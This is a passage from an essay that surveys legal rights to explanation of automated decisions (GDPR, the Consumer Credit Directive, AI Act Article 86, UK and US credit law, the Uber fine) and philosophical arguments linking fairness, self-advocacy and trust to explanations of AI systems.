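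Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company must show the information it wants to keep secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore still see only part of the information, but the authority or court would choose that part instead of the agency. In the American Loomis case, which concerned a tool used in sentencing, the courts accepted the developer's secrecy.

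According to the court, these requirements exist so that the person can understand and challenge the decision. The EU expert group had made the same argument in its non-binding guidelines. Given this purpose, even an accurate explanation falls short if it does not help the person understand or challenge the decision. The purpose also limits what the right can do for group fairness, since the judgment does not entitle an applicant to the bank's approval rates for women and men.

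Courts and regulators are still working out the details. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, and in April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on 31 pages of draft guidance, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Part of the draft covers how to distinguish a general explanation from a specific one.

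### Newer European rights

Since 20 November 2026, lenders have also had to comply with national laws that implement the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a consumer's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. The check doesn't have to be solely automated, so the loan applicant has a right under this article even though an officer can override her score.

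She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also ask for a human to step in, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Górski welcomes that the right applies more widely but finds its content "anything but clear", since "logic" could mean anything from the fact that the bank used a model to the model's formulas.

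Article 86 of the AI Act contains a third right, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and many public services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation may include little about the model's internal workings. A rejected job applicant, for example, might be told that software ranked the applications, that a manager read only the top thirty, and that a lack of experience put theirs lower.

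Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 in credit scoring, so the article will matter more for work, education and public benefits.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. Under the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the Act in general has applied since 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds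 that the right's practical reach therefore follows the later date. A deployer could rely on that view to refuse a request before then, though the person who made the request could respond that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would change Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. It would explicitly allow this even where a human could have made the decision. PPC Land reports that this was still a proposal as of August 2026.

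### Britain and the United States

Britain has already loosened its version, replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Rijo describes this as a reversal of the EU's default, because organisations may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under Article 22C, the safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. A British applicant refused by a bank can still challenge the decision, but the article does not specify that the information provided must include reasons.

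The United States has no general right to explanation, but it required explanations in consumer credit decades before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a model, an officer or both made the decision. Regulation B expressly rejects "you did not reach our qualifying score" as a reason, so the bank could not simply tell the applicant that she scored 74 and needed 80. But according to the official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It can cite "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

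In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars stating that lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming that their model was too complex. The Bureau withdrew this official interpretation of the law on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the statutory duty remains.

The American rule also has a different rationale from the European ones. When Congress added the duty in 1976, the Senate committee argued in its report that having to explain decisions would discourage creditors from discriminating, and that applicants would learn where their credit was deficient. Under the first argument, explanation promotes substantive fairness even if no applicant brings a challenge, because the lender is supposed to behave better in anticipation. This effect is less certain when the lender uses a model. A loan officer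 who would be embarrassed to write down the real reason may reconsider, but a lender can use a proxy for a protected characteristic without knowing it, and a stated reason such as "credit history" does not look discriminatory.

From 1 January 2027, new California rules will cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Businesses will have to tell people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and explain on request the logic that produced their result. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from the same day. New York City instead requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission bias audits and notify candidates.

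| Law | Trigger | Content | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15, as the CJEU reads it | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied; which data the organisation used and how | Understanding and challenging the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness check that involves automated processing | Logic and risks; significance and effects on the decision | Part of a set of rights to human intervention, comment and review |
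| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects the person considers harmful | The system's role; main elements of the decision | Giving people a basis for exercising their rights |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Safeguarding the person, alongside representations, human intervention and contestation |
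| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or other adverse action, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | Discouraging discrimination; educating applicants |
| California's rules (from January 2027) | Significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Notice beforehand; on request, the logic and the outcome | Informing people about the technology and their rights to opt out and to access |

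None of the rules in the table has trust as its stated purpose, although building trust was one of the main reasons for explanation in the official guidance.

### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. Uber has appealed. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

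The authority found two violations. One was that Uber's software deactivated drivers with no human involved. This covered temporary deactivations after suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones after low customer ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the suspected fraud included unnecessary detours to inflate fares. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for fraud were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

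The other violation was that Uber did not sufficiently inform drivers about its automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Article 13 for this violation, which concerns what a company tells people when it collects their data, and doesn't mention Article 15. So the Dutch authority punished Uber for leaving a human out of the decisions and for saying too little about its system in general, not for failing to explain a particular deactivation to the driver affected.

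The published accounts do not divide the fine between the two violations. The authority's public comments focused on the lack of human review, and its deputy chair said that somebody should have looked at these decisions first. That emphasis seems right for the drivers. Suppose the software flags a driver for a detour around a closed road. A person who checks before the account is deactivated can save the driver's income, whereas an explanation afterwards only helps the driver begin to contest the decision.

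### Whether people can use the right

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that giving individuals information gives them a real remedy. To use a right to explanation, a person has to know that a system made the decision, ask about it, understand the answer and then challenge an organisation that has lawyers. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to do this, and the people a bad system hurts most are likely to have the least. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply to organisations whether or not anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification.

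The record since then mostly supports them. CK had already won the original case when the Vienna court sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice in February 2022, and then waited three more years for an answer about a €10 contract. A Dutch survey in 2026 found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

In the Uber case, however, PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the French drivers request data about the decisions affecting their work, and those requests eventually led to the investigation. The drivers' individual rights became useful once organisations pooled them and a regulator took over. Likewise, anyone in the EU whom a similar system turns down can rely on the ruling CK won. Individual rights seem weak as the main protection against unfair systems, but they can supply the evidence that leads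 to stronger protection. They can also let a rejected candidate find out that the software misread her CV, which a New York bias audit will not reveal, although it spares her the work of complaining.

### Whether the explanations inform anyone

A second criticism is that customers who do ask for an explanation learn nothing useful from a technical one. Górski argues that such explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies with a duty of transparency only formally. He points to earlier studies in which lawyers looked at the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, which marked the passages of a text that mattered most to a model's classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure how to interpret it.

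In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision and asked them about the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and an applicant who was refused credit would probably have at least as much trouble with them.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) concludes that different areas of European law require different properties from an explanation method, and that current technical methods do not fully provide them, especially accuracy in describing the model. A later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) found that most of the research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

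The Dun & Bradstreet judgment answers part of this criticism. Sending a customer a list of SHAP scores they cannot understand does not satisfy the GDPR, so the fiction Górski describes is arguably a breach of the law that regulators have yet to pursue. The criticism is then about enforcement, and about companies that send whatever their software produces.

But a clear and correct explanation would still not show that the decision was justified. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that legal explanations presuppose a normative justification, and that counterfactuals and similar methods cannot turn a statistical inference into one. The CJEU requires the bank to describe the principles it applied, presumably including the 80 per cent rule, but not to show that they are good principles. Górski reads the duty more broadly and argues that an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive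 must include the legal and factual case for the decision. The words "significance and effects" partly support his reading, though a court could read them as covering only how much the score mattered.

Article 18(3) of the same directive may help the applicant more with her postcode. It requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If a postcode is not such information, the bank cannot lawfully use it, however well it explains the refusal. The applicant still needs some explanation, but only enough to learn that her postcode was an input.

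## Philosophical arguments from fairness to explanation

The applicant's legal claim to an explanation depends on the country she lives in and, in some places, on how much the loan officer contributed to the refusal. Philosophers have asked whether she also has a moral claim to one. Such a claim would hold wherever she lived, and people could use it to judge whether the law demands too much or too little. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the most developed argument that she has this moral claim.

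Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. one morning and execute him a year later without ever telling him the charge. K. cannot contest the case against him, and he could not have avoided arrest by obeying the rules, because he never learns what they are. The real-life counterpart is IMPACT, a scoring model that the Washington, D.C. school system introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers and used in deciding whom to fire. The model was complicated and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

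### Informed self-advocacy

K. and the teachers lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. The loan applicant would exercise it if she told the bank that its model disadvantages newcomers to the country, paid off her credit card before applying, or had the bank correct a debt that a clerk had entered twice.

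The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Many institutions, such as courts, welfare offices, employers and lenders, are hierarchical and non-voluntary. Some people in them make and apply the rules, and others have to live with the results.
2. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people subject to them can advocate for themselves in an informed way.
3. Opacity threatens that ability, whether it comes from an algorithm or from complicated institutional rules.
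4. Explanations of the rules and of their application protect the ability better than the alternatives do.
5. The cost of giving these explanations is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.
6. So people have a right to such explanations from these institutions.

Premise 2 contains the appeal to fairness. Vredenburgh supports it with the example of punishment, which most people consider legitimate only if the offender had a chance to avoid it by following the rules. Another example is competition, which is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what it takes to win.

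Premise 1 needs care when applied to a bank, because nobody forces the applicant to borrow. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it unavoidably coerces or manipulates people, or if it distributes goods that matter for justice and are too valuable to forgo. A mortgage is plausibly such a good where people need credit to get decent housing. A loan for a jet ski probably is not, so on this argument an applicant for one would have no right to an explanation, even if the bank used the same model to assess her.

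### What the bank would owe the applicant

To object to a decision or comment on a rule, the applicant needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and why the decision was appropriate under it. The bank's justification of its 80 per cent rule would cover much of this, but the bank would also have to tell her why it considers each kind of input, including her postcode, relevant to repayment.

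She needs a causal explanation in order to plan. By this Vredenburgh means general facts about what leads people to repay loans, together with the rules by which the bank judges them, rather than an account of how the model arrived at 74 per cent. The bank might tell her that borrowers with low debts relative to their income tend to keep up their payments, and that having low debts raises her score. If she followed this advice, she would become a safer borrower as well as getting a better score. The advice is useful only to the extent that the score depends on what actually causes repayment. If her postcode lowered her score, she could manage her debts perfectly for years and still lose points for where she lives.

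Neither explanation requires the bank to trace the calculation. The bank can keep a complicated model and describe it with simpler rules that give nearly the same results.

Vredenburgh defends premise 4 with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled service jobs that he was qualified for. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. Behm had bipolar disorder. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Although no employer had explained anything, his father, a retired lawyer, used this score to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that such evidence would not be enough for most people in Behm's position, who do not have a lawyer for a father and would not realise that a red score was grounds for complaint. Likewise, a candidate who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score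 needs to know why the employer uses that criterion before she can argue against it. She is unlikely to know that the employer takes credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are a doubtful sign of it.

The premises apply equally to human decisions. If the bank replaced its model with a committee that met in private and followed a 300-page manual, the applicant would have the same claim to know the rule, the reasons for it and how it applied to her.

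### Duties to the public

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the power of the decision-maker instead of the interests of the person affected. AI lets a few people shape the prospects of many others. Lazar argues that good results alone do not usually justify such power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures, including clear public rules and ways of holding them to account, and be authorised by the community they exercise it over. Under what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, members of that community must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these conditions.

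Lazar illustrates it with a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up litter she did not drop, and she cannot tell whether he is a constable. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give the man authority over her, although it meant to.

On this account the bank owes explanations mainly to the political community, which includes the applicant but also people who have never borrowed money. If the community calls on it to explain its decisions, the bank must be able to do so in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it does not have to write to everyone it refuses. An explanation of the whole decision system is usually enough. That would cover the rules the model applies, the data the developer trained it on, who chose the 80 per cent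 threshold and with what authority, and whether a trivial change in an application could reverse the result.

The argument fits a government agency better than a bank, since the public doesn't elect banks. Lazar does count credit decisions among the exercises of power at issue, and one could say that the public authorises lenders through the laws that license them. But a private lender might reasonably answer that it owes the public only compliance with those laws.

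In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk builds on both accounts and gives another reason to explain the policy instead of the single decision. A counterfactual explanation shows people how to get what they want but gives them no way to question the advice. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as give up alcohol or move house. This gives the parents some control over the outcome, but it also gives the agency a good deal of control over the parents. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, by standards that the public has set politically.

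### Duties of consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl start from the idea that decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about, whether or not they use an AI system. An earlier summary of the argument, *What We Owe to Decision Subjects* (Basl, Behrends and Grant, 2021), divides this into evidential and moral consideration. Roughly, the bank should take proper account of the evidence about the applicant and of the ways in which its decision matters morally. It might fail to do the first if its model couldn't take into account a loan she had repaid abroad, and the second if it set the threshold without considering how a mistaken refusal affects people.

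Transparency is then necessary only where the bank cannot give due consideration without it, and how much is necessary varies with the context. The bank, rather than the applicant, may be the one that needs the explanation. To judge whether the model left out something about an applicant, the loan officer has to understand that single decision. The people who chose the model have to understand it as a whole to judge whether postcodes are acceptable evidence about anybody. The bank could treat the applicant as it should even if she learned nothing.

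Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, base a claim to information on respect for people's ability to think and act for themselves. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque systems undermine people's autonomy when these systems make life-changing decisions. Both arguments favour giving the person affected an explanation, which the arguments of Lazar and of Grant, Behrends and Basl do not guarantee.

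### Whether a system can supply reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would serve fairness and autonomy but doubts that automated systems can provide the kind needed. One common way to explain an event is to name a difference maker, a factor without which the event would not have happened. With a very complex model, nobody may be able to identify one reliably. Even a correct difference maker may not show whether a decision was fair. Taylor imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. Loan history may have counted because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with wealth. The second would arguably be less fair, and the applicant cannot tell which it was without knowing the reason behind the criterion. But Taylor compares asking a model for its reasons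 to asking a cloud why it rained, because a model has none.

Vredenburgh can reply that the applicant is asking the bank for its reasons. Taylor anticipates this reply and notes that companies often keep their reasons secret too. But the bank could end its secrecy, and Taylor grants that it would then make sense to ask a company for its reasons.

The case is harder when nobody at the bank decided that loan history should count, and the training program found that it helped predict repayment. The only reason the bank can then honestly give is that loan history improves its predictions. The applicant can still dispute whether that reason justifies using an input that correlates with wealth, and if the bank can offer no further defence, that is important for her to know. Taylor's point is therefore a stronger objection to feature attributions, which only identify the input that made the difference,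 than to the normative explanations that Vredenburgh asks for.

Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes rather than by the reasons behind them. A system that keeps favouring the rich can be condemned for that alone. This works well for group fairness, but Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve the other purposes of explanation, such as protecting individual autonomy. For example, a rejected loan applicant cannot learn from a bank's approval rates what to do before she applies again.

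### Machines and people

Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. A related objection is that demands for explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) sets out the argument that human decision-making is opaque too, since nobody knows everything that goes on in a loan officer's head, yet we accept a short statement of reasons from the officer. The philosopher Alex London's observation that doctors often use treatments because they work, without knowing how, gives this argument some support.

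Vredenburgh's argument applies to the committee with the manual as much as to the model, so it does not set a double standard. If human institutions have been explaining less than the argument requires, they have owed people more all along. As Taylor says, this makes the conclusion more radical, though the law already requires some of it. American lenders, for example, must give reasons for any refusal.

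Peters, by contrast, denies that people and machines are equally opaque. People who give a reason for a decision tend to follow it in later decisions. A loan officer who tells one applicant that her credit history is too short has some incentive to treat the next applicant with a short history the same way, so the stated reason becomes a fairly good guide to what the officer will do. A list of feature attributions does not influence a model's later decisions in this way. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), go further and defend a double standard, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

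How much this helps the applicant depends on the officer. People also give reasons that sound better than their real ones, and an officer who dislikes the applicant's accent can cite her credit history instead. Peters's point may be most useful for showing why someone at the bank should have to endorse the reasons by name, since a person can keep later decisions consistent with the reasons they gave earlier.

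### Explanations that lay people can use

The conflict between accuracy and clarity in NIST's principles also creates a dilemma about cost for Vredenburgh's proposal. An applicant given a detailed explanation may have to pay an expert to make use of it. The bank could instead tailor an explanation to each person, but it would have to collect a lot of information about people's abilities and circumstances, which would be very expensive.

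Vredenburgh answers that people should have free access to experts and advocates, as they do to legal aid in criminal cases. Welfare offices used to provide something similar. When Indiana tried automating eligibility decisions, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them they had missed a signature. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns. If dozens of people like Behm came to the same office with the same red score, the adviser would have grounds for suspicion that none of them had alone.

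This is a good answer if the advisers are independent and have enough information about the decision. An adviser employed by the bank has reason to defend it, and an outside adviser may learn no more than the applicant did. The CJEU's reading of the GDPR, for instance, does not entitle the applicant to the algorithm, so her adviser might have to work from the same summary she received.

This is less of a problem for Lazar's account, because the explanation only has to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen, and journalists or campaigners can examine the system on everybody's behalf. But the account also implies that an applicant less competent than that has no complaint if she herself understands nothing.

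### Other ways to secure the same goods

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue more directly against a right to explanation. They consider explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions, explanations that public reason requires (roughly, that officials justify their power in terms citizens can accept), and higher-level explanations of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases a right to any of these would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They also see no good basis for demanding more justification of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on natural or social science.

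The objection about comparable policies has little force against Vredenburgh, whose argument concerns hierarchical and non-voluntary institutions, whether or not they are automated. The objection that other safeguards would work better is more serious, and the Behm case gives it some support. Behm's advantage over others was that he had a lawyer in the family. If everyone in his position had a free advocate, a red score alone might be enough to start a complaint, and the employer would have to justify its test only after the complaint began.

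Vredenburgh partly accepts this. American discrimination law requires an employer to justify its hiring practices once they show a troubling statistical pattern, for example if it hires one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Vredenburgh considers this more effective than demanding that decision-makers disclose their private motives up front, and allows the duty to explain to vary with the stakes and with whether the institution is distributing a benefit or something people are entitled to. The statistics determine when the employer has to give an explanation, but it still takes a normative explanation of the hiring process to settle whether the pattern is unfair.

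Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. This inference seems hasty, since rights often protect people against uncommon events. Even if most defendants were guilty, each would still have a right to hear the evidence, partly because nobody can pick out the innocent ones beforehand. Similarly, the applicant doesn't know whether her file is the one with the doubled debt. A better version of their objection would be that a less burdensome safeguard catches the same errors, such as letting every applicant check the data the bank holds on her. That would address errors of fact but not objections to a criterion.

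Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, suggest that part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". They argue that the goal should be for people to understand why a decision is correct, rather than transparency about the algorithm's inner workings, which they think does less for procedural fairness and for people's ability to contest decisions. Much of what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation would provide this understanding. Someone could therefore deny that the applicant has a right to know how the model works and still believe that she has a right to know why the refusal was correct.

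### The cost to accuracy

Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that this interest alone can support a general right to explanation. To serve self-advocacy, an explanation has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that somebody else can check it. They argue that both conditions conflict with making accurate decisions in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance. A driving examiner works from a fixed list of faults and can explain a fail without judging less accurately. A firm hiring its first head of research may only work out what it wants by meeting people, and it would probably choose worse if it had to commit to criteria that an outsider could check. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar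 conflict in AI systems. Lending falls somewhere between these two cases, because the bank knows that it wants borrowers who repay but has to discover which facts predict repayment.

One objection to premise 5 is that if the right forced the bank to replace its complex model with the simple one described earlier, 105 people who would have repaid would lose their loans. Vredenburgh's test of tolerable cost is whether any individual could reasonably reject the arrangement, so those people cannot add their complaints together. But each of them can still object that going without a loan is worse than not understanding a refusal.

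Vredenburgh hopes to avoid the choice by letting the bank decide with the complex model and explain with simpler rules. The conditions that Cordasco and Véliz set make this difficult. Rules that match the model most of the time will be wrong about some applicants, and an applicant who cannot see the model cannot tell whether she is one of them. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes may be explainable only by rather inaccurate rules. In those cases, an institution distributing harms or entitlements should give up an opaque procedure if the stakes are high and people cannot learn how to comply with it. If it is distributing benefits, looser explanations may be enough, as long as they leave competitors on an equal footing.

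Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, offers two further replies. First, studies have not found a clear inverse relationship between accuracy and explainability, so requiring explainability may often reduce accuracy only slightly. Second, an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the last word. In an experiment Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, while those advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they mostly stuck to their first answers when the system disagreed. The experiment shows that a bank cannot infer the quality of its decisions from the accuracy of its model, but it does not show that explaining the advice would have helped.

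Buijsman concludes that the final decision must be explainable but the AI need not be. The loan officer could decide on grounds that she can state and defend, and use an opaque model only for support, perhaps to flag applications for a second look. The applicant would then get real reasons from the person who acted on them. But Cordasco and Véliz hold that explainability conflicts with accuracy in human decisions too. An officer who may rely only on grounds that she can state and others can check has to ignore some of what she has learned from experience, and some good borrowers will be refused loans as a result.

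Where people are nonetheless owed a full explanation, Cordasco and Véliz base the duty on legality, fairness and trust. If fairness requires explanation because people must be able to object, the argument again depends on self-advocacy and premise 2. To be a separate ground, fairness would have to mean something like the equal treatment of rival candidates, which an employer might satisfy by showing an auditor that it judged them all by the same standard.

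The dispute is mainly about premise 4, the claim that explanations protect self-advocacy better than the alternatives do. Taylor would rely on outcomes instead, and Karlan and Kugelberg on other safeguards. The accuracy lost by requiring explanations also depends on how full an explanation people need to advocate for themselves. Premise 4 looks false for the doubled debt, because the applicant can correct that error with a copy of her data and a reviewer who has the power to change the decision. It looks true for her postcode, since she cannot respond to the bank's reasons for using it until the bank tells her what they are.

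## Philosophical accounts of trust and what they imply for explanation

Official guidance recommends explaining AI systems partly because explanations are supposed to build trust, and Cordasco and Véliz (2026) also count trust among the grounds for owing someone a full explanation. Whether trust is a good ground depends on what trust is. On some philosophical accounts, nobody can trust an AI model, and on others, a person who trusts a model has stopped asking how it works.

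As a second example alongside the loan, suppose a hospital uses a classifier to label skin lesions in photographs as cancerous or harmless. It did better than experienced dermatologists in tests, but nobody can explain how it tells the two apart.

### Trust as a justified expectation

On the simplest account, trusting something means expecting, for good reasons, that it will do its job when something is at stake. In this sense, people can trust a model as easily as a bridge. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the most precise version of this account, in which trust requires risk. When a model helps decide on a loan, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks losing a loan she deserves. An outside expert with nothing to lose can check whether the model works, but she is not in a position to trust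 or distrust it.

They also hold that people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as predict accurately, protect privacy or not discriminate by race. They call each such expectation a contract and use it to define three terms.

- A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this respect and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.
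- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change how much she trusts it.

Suppose the officer trusts the scoring model because its screens look professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so the officer may well be right about the model. But if someone secretly put a worse model behind the same screens, the officer would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. An explanation could fail this test too, because if officers find any tidy list of reasons reassuring, the list will also reassure them about the worse model.

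The definition leaves open how much trust is right. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a causal link does not justify any specific level of trust. An officer whose trust drops only slightly when the model becomes much worse has warranted trust by this definition but still trusts the model far too much.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's observable reasoning. A person gains it only if she understands how the model actually reasons and that reasoning matches her prior idea of how it should reason. A patient might trust a doctor in this way for citing respected studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's observed behaviour, much as a patient might trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

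Intrinsic trust is the kind that calls for explanation, but an explanation may not be enough to produce it. A patient who doesn't know how to recognise skin cancer will not gain intrinsic trust from even a clear account of the classifier, because she has nothing to compare it with. The loan applicant, however, probably thinks that her income should count and her street should not, so an account of the model's reasoning could raise or lower her trust for good reasons.

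Extrinsic trust requires a good evaluation of the model but no explanation of it. The evidence can come from experts, from the model's record in use or from a set of test cases. Whatever the source, the cases evaluated must resemble those the model will handle later, and the results must show whether the model fulfils the contract in question. High overall accuracy, for example, does not establish that a model treats two ethnic groups alike. Equal performance on large, representative samples of both groups would be better evidence, though no single statistic captures everything people mean by fairness.

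An explanation can also help someone use a mediocre model. In an example adapted from Jacovi and colleagues, a model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation shows that it is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the self-employed. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, but the officer now knows when to follow it. The officer could have learned the same thing from a table of error rates by type of applicant.

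On this account, explanations should produce warranted distrust as well as warranted trust. An explanation therefore succeeds if it leads the bank to abandon a bad model.

### Reliability without explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough for trust. Von Eschenbach (2021) argues that transparency is a necessary condition of trust. Durán and Jongsma (2021), writing about medicine, defend computational reliabilism. As Ferrario and Loi summarise it, people are justified in believing an opaque algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the algorithm. For instance, a physician could compare its diagnoses with those she would have made without it.

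Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether transparency is necessary. Ferrario and Loi quote them as writing both that more transparency is not always necessary and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi think the first statement fits the theory better. This seems right, because the theory is meant to show how people can establish that a system is reliable without examining its inner workings.

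Suppose the skin classifier was right about 950 of 1,000 test photographs and experienced dermatologists were right about 880. A patient deciding whether to have a lesion removed has a strong reason to follow the classifier, even though nobody can explain it. London observed that doctors use many treatments without knowing how they work. If justified trust of this kind required transparency, patients would be wrong to trust those treatments.

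But a track record supports trust only in cases like those it covers. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, note that some algorithms for detecting skin cancer have performed significantly worse on dark skin. Suppose a classifier gets 882 of 900 test photographs of light skin right (98 per cent), but only 68 of 100 photographs of dark skin. Its overall accuracy of 95 per cent would badly mislead a patient with dark skin.

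The remedy is to report results by skin tone and test the classifier on more photographs of dark skin. An explanation of the classifier might have prompted someone to check, but it could not have replaced the check. So the example supports a stricter form of reliabilism, in which the track record must cover people like the patient, rather than a requirement of transparency.

Zanotti and colleagues also raise the problem of who is responsible when an opaque system gets a diagnosis wrong. Responsibility depends on who chose the system, who tested it and who was supposed to check its results. A record of accuracy doesn't show this, and neither does an explanation of which parts of the photograph mattered.

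Reliabilism is less convincing for the loan than for the diagnosis. The patient and her doctor agree on what a correct diagnosis is, and a biopsy will usually reveal it. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its record is incomplete. Even a complete record of accurate predictions would not settle whether the bank may count an applicant's postcode against her, so she needs the bank's reasons to judge that.

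### Engineering for trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues criticise the assumption, which they find in dozens of papers, that explainability is a suitable way to produce trust. They give three reasons why an explanation might not raise a person's trust: she may already trust the system completely, she may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault. In the last case, it would be bad if her trust went up.

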